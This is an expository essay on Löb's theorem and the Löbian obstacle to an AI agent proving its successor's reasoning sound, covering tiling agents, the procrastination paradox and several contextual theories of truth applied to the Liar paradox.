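# Can contextual theories of truth help agents trust their successors' reasoning?

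## The obstacle to proving that a successor reasons soundly

In research on artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An advanced agent might build another agent or rewrite its own program. The original agent is the *parent*, and the new agent or rewritten version is its *successor*. Before the parent hands over its work, it needs some assurance that the successor reasons correctly. If both agents reason by mathematical proof, an obvious approach is for the parent to prove that everything its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out such a proof in the simplest case, where both agents use the same consistent axioms.

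The difficulty resembles the Liar paradox, which arises from a sentence that denies its own truth. Some philosophers answer the paradox with a *contextual theory of truth*, on which what such a sentence expresses, or what the word "true" applies to, changes with the context in which someone reasons. The proof of Löb's theorem also uses a sentence that refers to itself, so a change of context might conceivably help a parent accept its successor's proofs. This suggestion rests on a similarity between two proofs and is not a result from either field. Judging it requires knowing exactly which step prevents the parent from proving that its successor reasons soundly.

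Much of the work on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire. He explains that so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem because it shows, in a simple form, the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### Theories that can describe their own proofs

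A formal *theory* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure can decide what is an axiom and what is a correct step, so a computer can check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. Provability is relative to a theory, because a sentence that one theory cannot prove is trivially a theorem of another theory that adopts it as an axiom.

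A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, so its theorems are useless for guiding action.

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but we can also encode them as numbers. If we assign 1 to the symbol "0" and 2 to the symbol "=", the string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. The product 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90 encodes this sequence as one number, and factoring 90 recovers the string. The same method encodes a whole proof as a single, very large number. Logicians call such a number a *Gödel number*, after Kurt Gödel, and write ⌜A⌝ for the Gödel number of the sentence A. As *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* explains, this encoding turns properties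 of formulas and proofs into properties of numbers, which an arithmetical theory can express.

One such property is that the number p codes a correct proof of the sentence with code x. Call the arithmetical formula for it Proof(p, x). The *provability predicate* is then the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". For a theory T, the notation □A abbreviates the claim, in the language of arithmetic, that T proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three *derivability conditions*, due to Löb, that this predicate meets in Peano arithmetic:

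- First condition: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Second condition: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Third condition: T proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because a proof of A is a concrete object, and T can verify by calculation that it is a proof. The second reflects the fact that a proof of A and a proof of A → B can be combined into a proof of B. The third is the first condition formalized as a theorem of T.

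The list omits an implication one might expect, □A → A (if A is provable, then A holds). A *reflection principle* for T supplies this implication for each sentence A. People who believe that Peano arithmetic is sound believe every instance of its reflection principle, but this doesn't settle whether Peano arithmetic proves those instances.

### The Liar and Tarski's theorem

The plain Liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true." Suppose it is true. Then things are as it describes, so it is not true. Suppose instead that it is not true. Then, again, things are as it describes, so it is true. Both halves of the argument rely on the *truth schema*, the pattern

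True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A,

whose instances include "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white."

Arithmetic can express self-reference without the word "this", so the looseness of that word doesn't explain the paradox. Gödel's *diagonal lemma* states that for any formula C(x) there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). In effect, B means that B itself has the property C.

Suppose that a theory T had a formula True(x) for which it proved every instance of the truth schema. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not True(x)", gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). The schema gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. T therefore proves that L is true if and only if L is not true, so T is inconsistent. Hence a consistent theory that can express basic arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language, which is Alfred Tarski's theorem.

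Provability does not lead to the same contradiction. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with G ↔ ¬□G. If T is sound, G is true but unprovable, which is possible because a sentence can be true without being provable. However, this difference between truth and provability causes a problem when T is used to reason about whether its own theorems are true.

### Löb's theorem

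In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability must be provable. Löb answered by proving that, for any sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Henkin's sentence H satisfies H ↔ □H, so T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem T proves H.

The proof needs only the diagonal lemma, the three derivability conditions and some elementary logic. Assume that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

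1. B ↔ (□B → A). The diagonal lemma supplies this B, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A".
2. □(B → (□B → A)). The first condition, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □B → □(□B → A). The second condition, applied to line 2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A). The second condition again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □B → □□B. The third condition.
6. □B → □A. From lines 4 and 5.
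7. □B → A. From line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. B. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □B. The first condition, applied to line 8.
10. A. From lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7. Everything up to line 6 holds for any sentence A, true or false.

Replacing "provable" with "true" in this argument gives Curry's paradox, a relative of the Liar that starts from "if this sentence is true, then A" and appears to prove any A. The truth schema allows the step from True(⌜A⌝) to A, which leads to absurdity. With provability, T can stay consistent, but only if it proves □A → A just for those sentences A that it also proves.

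Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Since T refutes 0 = 1, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* gives the same derivation and points out that the theorem applies to every predicate that meets the derivability conditions. A designer therefore cannot avoid the obstacle merely by coding the proofs differently.

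### Agents that act only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, applied Löb's theorem to agents. Their agent has a goal and a default outcome, which is what happens if the agent does nothing. It takes an action only after proving in its own theory that the action either reaches the goal or leaves the default outcome in place. Any action with such a proof is acceptable, so the agent does not compare probabilities or search for the best action.

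For example, suppose an agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns 20 dollars if the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses 1,000 dollars for any other setting. A guess would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time to be worth making, so it is reasonable to insist on a proof. Let Good(a, b) be the claim that writing a and b earns the 20 dollars, which is true exactly when a + b = 8 and a × b = 12. The only solution is 2 and 6, in either order. An agent that considers 2 and 6 can prove Good(2, 6) by checking one sum and one product.

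Suppose the agent builds a successor to set the registers in its place. The parent reasons in a theory T and the successor in a theory T′. Building a successor is an action, so the parent must prove in T that if it builds the successor, the outcome will be 20 dollars or untouched registers.

Hardly anyone expects a practical AI system to reason by proof alone. MIRI's research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defends the model on the grounds that engineers use formal logic when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software. An agent about to approve a potentially dangerous change to itself might need something similar for that decision, even if it uses other methods elsewhere.

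### The step that needs a reflection principle

The parent can read the successor's program. Suppose the program contains the same safeguard as the parent's own: it writes to the registers only after it has found a proof in T′ that the setting is good. The parent's argument then has this form, where □′ is the provability predicate for T′:

1. For all a and b, if the successor writes a and b, then □′Good(a, b).
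2. For all a and b, if □′Good(a, b), then Good(a, b).
3. So for all a and b, if the successor writes a and b, then Good(a, b).

The parent wants to establish line 3, since a successor that writes nothing leaves the default outcome in place. It can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's code. Line 2 is a reflection principle for T′, restricted to sentences about registers. The parent can't establish it by inspecting the code, because it concerns whether the axioms of T′ lead only to truths.

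Suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory, so that T′ = T. One instance of line 2 is that if T proves that 3 and 5 is a good setting, then it is a good setting. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this instance only if T proves Good(3, 5), which would require a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. A consistent T has no such proof. The parent knows that 3 and 5 is not a good setting, but it cannot show that its successor will never find a "proof" that it is, because that would require showing that T is consistent. The corresponding instance for 2 and 6 is easy to prove, but only because T proves Good(2, 6) without any help from the successor.

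For this task, it would be enough for the parent to know that T′ is consistent. T′ proves the correct result of every finite calculation, so it could prove Good(3, 5) only if it were inconsistent. But a consistent theory can prove a false claim that some event will eventually happen, because no finite calculation can refute such a claim. For goals that depend on such claims, the parent needs to know that T′ is sound, at least for the sentences on which the successor will act.

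The gap also arises when the choice is less stark than reaching the goal or doing nothing. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied an agent with a *fallback policy*, a default action for each thing it might observe. A component called the suggester may propose a different action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility (the average value of its possible results) is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. In the register task, the fallback could be to leave the registers alone, which is worth 0.

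Suppose this agent considers a successor of the same design whose fallback policy is at least as good as its own. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will always take either its fallback action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, the parent must again infer that an action is at least as good from the fact that T′ proves it is. Fallenstein and Soares show that T can complete the argument with the reflection principle, but cannot get past this step without it. They also show that if T contained the principle for itself, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. In the register task, T would prove that losing 1,000 dollars is no worse than leaving the registers alone.

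### Checking a proof and trusting an unseen one

The parent can still use a proof that it has in hand. Suppose that, before it acts, the successor sends back a proof in T that 2 and 6 is a good setting. The parent checks the proof line by line. Since every line uses only the axioms and rules of T, the parent now has its own proof of Good(2, 6), without needing a view on whether T as a whole is sound.

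This holds for any sentence A and any particular number p. T always proves

Proof(p, ⌜A⌝) → A,

because a finite calculation settles whether p codes a proof of A. If it does, then A is a theorem of T, and the implication follows from A. If it does not, T can prove that it does not, and the implication holds because its first half is false. So T has a separate guarantee for each individual candidate. Löb's theorem concerns the single sentence that covers all candidates at once, "for every p, if Proof(p, ⌜A⌝), then A". That sentence is equivalent to □A → A, and T proves it only when it already proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a closely related example: a formula saying that x does not code a proof of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic proves this of each number separately, yet it does not prove that it holds of all numbers.

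The parent needs the general sentence because it has to decide at the time of building, before the successor has proved anything. It must suppose that the successor will find some proof about a setting the parent has not worked out, and infer from this alone that the setting is good.

In the register task, the parent can avoid the logical problem by running the successor's program in advance. It sees the program write 2 and 6, checks the arithmetic and approves. But Soares and Fallenstein observe that if a parent could work out all its successor's actions beforehand, the successor would be no smarter than the parent, and there would be little point in building it. They credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with naming this the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than they are. The parent could also avoid the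 logical problem by having the successor submit each proof for approval, but then the parent would have to stay in operation and check everything, which is impossible if the successor is meant to replace it.

### The Löbian obstacle

Ideally, the parent would argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. Soares and Fallenstein write that this kind of reasoning seems desirable, and they list the difficulty of securing it without paradox among the open problems in their agenda. A parent confined to proofs in a consistent theory T cannot establish the first premise, that T is sound, even if an outside observer could reasonably believe it.

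Adding the premise as an axiom does not solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down a theory that extends ordinary set theory and includes a reflection principle for itself. But this theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. It therefore proves every statement, including Good(3, 5), and an agent that used it could justify writing 3 and 5 with a formally valid proof and lose 1,000 dollars.

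Adding to T a reflection principle for T alone is safer. If T is sound, so is the enlarged theory, and a parent that uses the enlarged theory can prove line 2 for a successor that uses plain T. But the enlarged theory proves that T is consistent, and T does not, so the successor reasons in a strictly weaker theory than its parent, and its own successor would need a weaker one still. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a parent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound seems able to trust only successors with weaker theories. "Trust" has a narrow meaning here. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, equates it with the ability to prove formally that any later agent's conclusions will be true.

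Researchers disagree about how far the obstacle extends beyond agents of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein write that many of the same difficulties carry over straightforwardly to early systems that assign probabilities to logical sentences. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

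## What a rule for trusting successors must achieve

The Löbian obstacle limits what a parent can prove about its successor's theory. To get around it, a designer has to decide what the parent needs to be able to do, because "trust" can mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of trust

In the strictest kind of trust, a parent proves that its successor's theory is sound, at least for the sentences on which the successor will act. A parent may also simply rely on the successor's conclusions. When it learns that the successor has concluded A, it accepts A and acts on it. A proof of soundness would justify this reliance, but people rely on pocket calculators without one. A parent might likewise follow a rule that lets it rely on a successor whose theory it cannot prove sound.

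Demski and colleagues instead define trust by preference, so that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. They apply this definition to an agent at the moment of a single decision, so an agent can trust or distrust its later self. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, since an agent may leave its successor alone only because every available change would make things worse.

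A parent can have one of these kinds of trust in its successor without having another. Suppose the successor in the register task tries only numbers up to 5, and the parent can prove that the successor's theory is sound. The parent can rely on everything this successor concludes, but would prefer to widen its search, because it will never find the solution, 2 and 6. A parent with no view on whether its successor's theory is sound may still have no wish to modify the successor if the only available change is a slower processor. We therefore need a further argument to draw conclusions about one kind of trust from a result about another.

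### The Vingean principle

Whichever kind of trust a designer aims for, the Vingean principle requires the parent to reach it through abstract reasoning about the successor's properties, without predicting its particular actions. For example, someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do cannot predict its moves, but may be able to prove that it will make only legal ones. Demski and colleagues require any result about tiling to satisfy this principle.

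The condition is easy to violate by accident. Demski and colleagues concede that an assumption in one of their own theorems almost violates it, because the assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, fails to reflect the principle. They regard formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

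Abstract reasoning cannot identify every good successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no universal certifier of self-improvements exists. The result is related to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. It would therefore be unfair to reject a rule because it turns down some good successors. It is more reasonable to require that the rule approve successors of a specified design, above all those that share the parent's design.

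### Four demands on the rule

One of the four demands in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper is that agents should be able to keep approving successors indefinitely, with no successor using a weaker theory than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares describe a construction that fails this demand. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus a reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus a reflection principle for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀, and the same argument cannot justify an eighth. Starting from a higher number allows more successors, but the chain still ends.

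Endless tiling also requires every property that the argument for trust depends on to persist from one agent to the next, as Demski and colleagues point out. Suppose a parent approves its successor because the successor acts only on proofs. If the successor does not hold its own successors to the same standard, the third agent in the chain may act on guesses.

The rule should also let an agent that accepts every instance of a general claim accept the claim itself. The standard example uses the sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. Each starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. Rewriting that term with powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence that starts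 from 4, which is 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60 and 83, and takes about 7 × 10^121,210,694 steps to reach 0.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic proves this for each starting number. It also proves the sentence "for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence from n reaches 0." But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0." An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore knows that it would accept the claim for any particular number, but it does not accept the general claim.

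The demand comes from an objection that the mathematician Nik Weaver raised in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005). Weaver was writing about predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets out of what they already have. Many logicians held that a predicativist could accept each of a series of ever longer infinite orderings, but could not accept that all of them were legitimate. Weaver replied that if we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, the actor should be able to see this too. The actor could then go beyond the set, for instance by asserting that the set is consistent.

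Weaver allows for exceptions. The actor might not recognize infinite sets, or its language might be unable to express consistency. It might also see that each statement has an acceptable proof, yet be unable to move from this to accepting them all. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would stop anyone at this point, but an agent that uses Peano arithmetic does stop there.

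Taken literally, though, the demand is too strong. Let C(n) be the claim that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in a theory T. T can prove "for every n, T proves C(n)" by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, T can prove C(n) by a finite calculation. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(n). If T could always infer "for every n, this holds of n" from "for every n, T proves this of n", it would therefore prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

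Therefore, no proposal can close the gap completely inside one consistent theory. A proposal has to specify where the agent accepts the general claim, such as in a stronger theory or a different context, and how the agent may then use it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also require that an agent be able to approve its own program. This matters even for an agent with no plans to change. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an action determines both what the agent does to the world and its own next state, so keeping the same program is also a choice of successor. They expect an advanced agent to modify itself regularly but to leave most of its design intact most of the time. Suppose the agent in the register task wants a faster multiplication routine. It has to approve the whole new version, including the unchanged proof search. If it cannot approve the proof search, it must reject the new version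 even if it finds nothing wrong with the multiplication routine.

A chain of successors could continue forever and still fail this demand. If each agent could approve only successors whose theory differed from its own, no agent could approve an exact copy of itself.

The remaining requirement is that an agent should treat a separate machine that runs the agent's own theory as it treats its own reasoning, even if the machine is not a successor. Suppose an agent uses a theory T and has verified that a server elsewhere searches for proofs in T. The server reports that it has proved A, but the proof is too long to send. The agent would have accepted A if it had found the same proof itself. From the report it learns only that T proves A, and Löb's theorem prevents it from inferring A from this unless it finds its own proof. A rule fails the requirement if it tells an agent to believe whatever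 its own later versions conclude but to ignore the same conclusion from the server. The two machines provide equally good evidence, and which of them counts as "the agent" doesn't affect whether A is true.

### The procrastination paradox

All four demands require more trust, and a careless rule could meet them by trusting too much. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants someone to press a button some day and does not care when. At each time step it either presses the button or waits. If it waits, the same program faces the same choice at the next step.

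Call the agent at step n "agent n", so that agent n + 1 is its successor. Let P(n) be the claim that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will do so. In other words, agent n waits only if it has a proof of P(n + 1). Finally, suppose that each agent's theory contains a reflection principle for its successor's theory. Agent n can now reason as follows:

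1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or wait.
2. If agent n + 1 presses the button, P(n + 1) is true.
3. If agent n + 1 waits, it has a proof of P(n + 2), because its program does not let it wait for any other reason.
4. If agent n + 1 has a proof of P(n + 2), then P(n + 2) is true, by the reflection principle.
5. If P(n + 2) is true, then so is P(n + 1), because P(n + 1) requires only that agent n + 1 or a later agent press the button.
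6. So P(n + 1) is true in either case.

Agent n has proved P(n + 1), so it waits. Every other agent can find the same proof, so they all wait. Nobody ever presses the button, so each agent has proved something false.

The argument works even if every agent has a different theory, because line 4 uses the reflection principle only for the next agent's theory. An endless chain in which each theory contains an unrestricted reflection principle for the next therefore cannot consist of sound theories. If all the agents use the same theory, this is expected, since that theory is inconsistent.

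The agents' mistake depends on the lack of a deadline. If only a press by step 100 counted, agent 100 could not prove in a sound theory that a later press would count, so it would press the button. The earlier agents would have been right to wait. A reward that shrinks with every delay would also remove the reason to wait. The paradox matters even though delay does some harm in most real tasks, because it shows that the agents' theories prove something false about what the agents will do. A designer has no guarantee that the falsehoods such theories prove are limited to the button.

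Agents that use plain ZFC cannot take line 4, so this argument gives them no proof that someone will press the button later, and the first agent presses it at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The inference a parent needs to approve a good successor also lets these agents put off their task forever. Fallenstein and Soares add that the informal argument requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities is subject to almost the same paradox.

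*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the two problems as a pair. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning run into the Löbian obstacle and become inconsistent. Those that do so without a reason can remain consistent, but they are unsound and may procrastinate. A good rule has to avoid both failures. It might do this by treating claims that a finite calculation can settle, such as those about the registers, differently from claims that something will happen some day.

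### Five tests

In each of these tests, the parent knows the successor's program but cannot predict its specific actions. Anyone judging a rule should also say which kind of trust it provides.

1. Endless tiling: can agents approve successors without end, with no successor using a weaker theory than its parent?
2. From each to all: if an agent knows that it would accept every instance of a claim, can it accept the general claim, and in which theory or context?
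3. Own program: can an agent approve an exact copy of itself?
4. Outside provers: does an agent accept a conclusion from a separate machine on the same terms as it would from its successor, if both use the same theory?
5. Procrastination: if every agent in an endless chain follows the rule, does one of them press the button?

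## Which contextual theory of truth to use

The Liar is the sentence "this sentence is not true." One reply to it is that it is neither true nor false. But then the Liar is not true, and since that is the Liar itself, we seem to have proved it, so it must be true after all. This is called the *Strengthened Liar*. In *The Liar in Context*, Glanzberg (2001) argues that a consistent theory of truth is not enough to escape it. He describes a consistent theory that proves neither that the Liar is true nor that it is false. People who use this theory to find out what is true will notice that it does not count the Liar as true. They will conclude that the Liar is not true, and so assert the Liar.

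Rudnicki (2019), in *The Liar, Contextualism, and the Stalnakerian View of Context*, gives an example in which Obama says at noon, "What Obama says at noon is not true." Clinton hears this and later repeats the sentence word for word. Obama's statement leads to a contradiction, so it is not true. Clinton's statement seems true for exactly this reason. Keith Simmons calls this Repetition in *Paradox, Repetition, Revenge* (2015), and also finds it in paradoxes about sets and definitions. Contextual theories accept both verdicts and explain them by a change between the two statements, but they disagree about what changes.

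### A growing range of propositions

Charles Parsons proposed in 1974 that the range of available *propositions* changes with context. A proposition is what a sentence expresses in a context, and on this view propositions are the things that are true or false. Someone who says "Everything was destroyed by the fire" usually means everything in a particular house, and the context sets this limit. In *A Contextual-Hierarchical Approach to Truth and the Liar Paradox*, Glanzberg (2004) argues that talk about truth is limited in a similar way. On his account, to call a sentence true is to claim that it expresses some true proposition, where "some" covers only the propositions available in the context.

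On this reading, the Liar is the sentence L, "L expresses no true proposition." In a context c, we can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L expresses a proposition q.
2. If q is true, then L expresses no true proposition, because that is the content of q. So q is not true.
3. If q is not true, then L expresses no true proposition, because q is the only proposition it expresses. That is the content of q, so q is true.
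4. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so L expresses no proposition.
5. So L expresses no true proposition.
6. Step 5 is L itself, which we have now proved. So L expresses a true proposition.

Step 6 contradicts step 4 if both are about c. Parsons and Glanzberg avoid the contradiction by taking step 6 to be about a wider context c′. L has no proposition to express in c, but in c′ it expresses the true proposition that L expresses no true proposition among those available in c.

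For Glanzberg, a context that allows finer distinctions makes more propositions available, because a proposition is a set of possible circumstances, the ones in which it is true. For example, if speakers can distinguish only sunny days from rainy ones, there are two circumstances and four sets of them. If they can also distinguish warm days from cold ones, there are four circumstances and 16 sets. In *Context and Unrestricted Quantification* (2006), Glanzberg holds that for every context there is another with a wider range, so no use of "everything" covers absolutely everything.

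### Changes in the word "true"

Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the word "true" depends on context, as "I" and "now" do. In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard explains the theory with a story about a visitor who writes on a blackboard, "No sentence on the board in room 399 is true." The visitor believes he is in room 398, but he is in room 399, and nothing else is written on the board.

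Burge gives each use of "true" a subscript. The sentence on the board denies that it is trueᵢ. It is *pathological* at level i, which roughly means that it has no truth value there, so it is not trueᵢ. Reflecting on this, we use "true" in a broader sense, trueₖ, where k is greater than i. The sentence is trueₖ because it correctly denies being trueᵢ. Its meaning stays the same while the sense of "true" we use to evaluate it changes.

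Glanzberg doubts that "true" has a hidden element of this kind, because such elements usually have grammatical effects. "Small" means small for some comparison class, and the class can vary within a single sentence, as in "Most species have members that are small for that species." He finds no similar construction with "true".

Simmons (2018), in *Semantic Singularities*, also treats "true" as sensitive to context, but without Burge's hierarchy of levels. Just as division is defined for every divisor except zero, each use of "true" applies everywhere except to a few *singularities*. Obama's statement is a singularity of "true" as Obama uses the word at noon. The statement says that it is not true in that sense, which is correct. Someone who reflects on it later uses "true" in a context where the statement is no longer a singularity, and so can call it true. Simmons wants each use to have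 as few singularities as possible, so a person who remarks that "snow is white" is true need not exclude Obama's statement from what "true" covers.

### Statements about limited situations

Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, in their 1987 book *The Liar*, treat a statement as a claim about a *situation*, a limited part of the world modeled as a collection of facts. In this theory, the situation is what changes between contexts. A Liar statement about a situation s is true exactly when s contains the fact that the statement is not true. If s contained that fact, the statement would be both true and not true. So s cannot contain it, and the statement is false.

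It is then a fact that the statement is not true, but this fact lies outside s. Adding it to s produces a larger situation s′. It is now true to say, about s′, that the original statement is not true. Glanzberg acknowledges that this account resembles his own, in which the range of propositions grows. But he objects that it assumes, without explaining why, that circumstances with facts about truth differ from those without them.

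### Gaifman's evaluation procedure

Haim Gaifman published the technical core of a different theory in 1988. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman 1992) explains that the theory assigns truth values to *tokens*, which are particular utterances or inscriptions of a sentence, and not to the sentence *type* they share. Gaifman then generalizes from tokens to *pointers*, which are any objects used to pick out a sentence, so that the theory also covers sentences nobody has written down, such as the negation of the sentence on line 3.

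Each pointer receives one of three values: T for true, F for false, or GAP. GAP means that the procedure has recognized a failure, which later statements can then report. There are three groups of rules:

- Standard rules: statements about ordinary matters get their values from the facts. "Not" reverses T and F. A statement with "or" is T if either part is T, and F if both parts are F. "X is true" takes the value of X if that value is T or F, and "X is false" takes the opposite value.
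- Gap rules: suppose that a set of statements without values forms a closed loop, so that each leads to all the others and none depends on a statement without a value outside the set. If no rule can make any of them T or F, they all receive GAP together. A single statement also receives GAP if everything it depends on has a value but no rule makes it T or F.
- Jump rules: if X has the value GAP, then "X is true" and "X is false" are both F, unless they have already received GAP themselves.

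Suppose a parent and its successor share a log. The successor wants to reject its parent's latest estimate, which it expects to find in entry 1, and writes, "Entry 1 is not true." But the log is empty, so the successor's own sentence becomes entry 1. The parent reads it and writes the same sentence, "Entry 1 is not true," as entry 2. The successor comments on this in entry 3: "Entry 2 is true." The procedure evaluates the log as follows:

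1. The value of entry 1 depends on whether entry 1 is true, which depends on entry 1 again. This is a closed loop, and no standard rule applies, so entry 1 receives GAP.
2. Entry 2 depends on entry 1, but entry 1 does not depend on entry 2, so entry 2 is outside the loop. By a jump rule, the part "Entry 1 is true" is F when it occurs within entry 2.
3. "Not" reverses this value, so entry 2 is T.
4. By a standard rule, entry 3 is also T.

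The successor's first statement has failed, and the parent has truly said so in the same words. "True" has the same meaning in both entries, which differ only in their places in the network. "Entry" and "1" also refer to the same things in both, so there is no ambiguous term to replace.

The facts can also determine whether a loop causes a failure. In an example adapted from Gaifman's, the parent writes, "What my successor writes is true," and the successor writes, "Either 3 × 5 = 12 or what my parent writes is false." The first half of the successor's statement is F, so each statement's value depends on the other's, and both receive GAP. If a third machine writes that the parent's statement is not true, its statement is T. If the successor had written 2 × 6 = 12 instead of 3 × 5 = 12, its statement would be T whatever the parent had written. The parent's statement would then be T, and the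 third machine's would be F.

Gaifman proves that the order in which we apply the rules doesn't affect the result. Two pointers to the same sentence can differ in value only if one of them has the value GAP. If each statement depends on only finitely many others, then for each failure, some statement can truly report it. But theories that assign values to sentence types must give entries 1 and 2 the same value, so the attempt to report the failure also fails, as does any attempt to report that second failure. Gaifman calls such a sentence a black hole.

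### Does anything justify the shift?

In *Against Stepping Back* (2006), Christopher Gauker objected to the idea that we can "step back" from a Liar sentence and judge it true from another context. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, this idea is a mistake that comes from failing to relativize truth.

In the argument about L, if we write the context into the sentence, step 5 becomes "L expresses no true proposition in c." Gauker objects that once we have proved this in c, we could stop there. L may express a true proposition in some other context c′, he says, "but we lack a reason to think so" (quoted in Murzi and Rossi 2018, *Reflection Principles and the Liar in Context*). A shift to c′ would prevent a contradiction, which gives us a motive for wanting it but does not show that it occurs.

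The objection matters even more for an agent than for a theory of language. A parent that accepts its successor's theorems after a change of context needs a reason to expect them to be true. Avoiding a contradiction does not provide one, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Glanzberg's answer draws on linguistics. He argues that a context includes a running record of what is *salient*, meaning what the conversation is about at that point. If someone says, "I broke a wine glass last night. It was expensive," then "it" can refer to the glass because the first sentence made the glass salient, even if the conversation takes place in a shop full of glasses. Linguists use this idea to explain many phenomena unrelated to the Liar, so Glanzberg did not invent it to solve the paradox.

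On this account, the conversation about L begins with a record containing little more than arithmetic, which is enough to talk about sentences. At step 4, the speaker first asserts something about what L expresses without relying on an assumption. This makes the relation between sentences and the propositions they express salient, so the relation joins the record. Adding this relation allows finer distinctions than arithmetic alone, so more propositions become available, and the context has shifted by step 5.

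Murzi and Rossi reply that a shift between steps 4 and 5 is implausible, because step 5 follows from step 4 by pure logic. If L expresses no proposition, it expresses no true one. They also argue that the shift comes too late. When Lisa says "I am cold" and Michael answers "I am not cold," Michael's utterance makes him the speaker, so "I" refers to him at once. Likewise, if step 4 makes the expression relation salient, the context should change at step 4. But then step 4 would be about c′, whereas steps 1 to 3 refute only the assumption that L expresses a proposition in c.

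In the wine glass example, "it" can refer to the glass only after the first sentence has introduced it. A similar defense could be that the context changes just after step 4. But then step 5 becomes "L expresses no true proposition in c′." This is not L, which is about c, so the argument never reaches the conclusion that L is true. Murzi and Rossi instead place the shift between steps 5 and 6, where someone who has proved a sentence goes on to call it true. They justify this placement by analogy with reflection principles.

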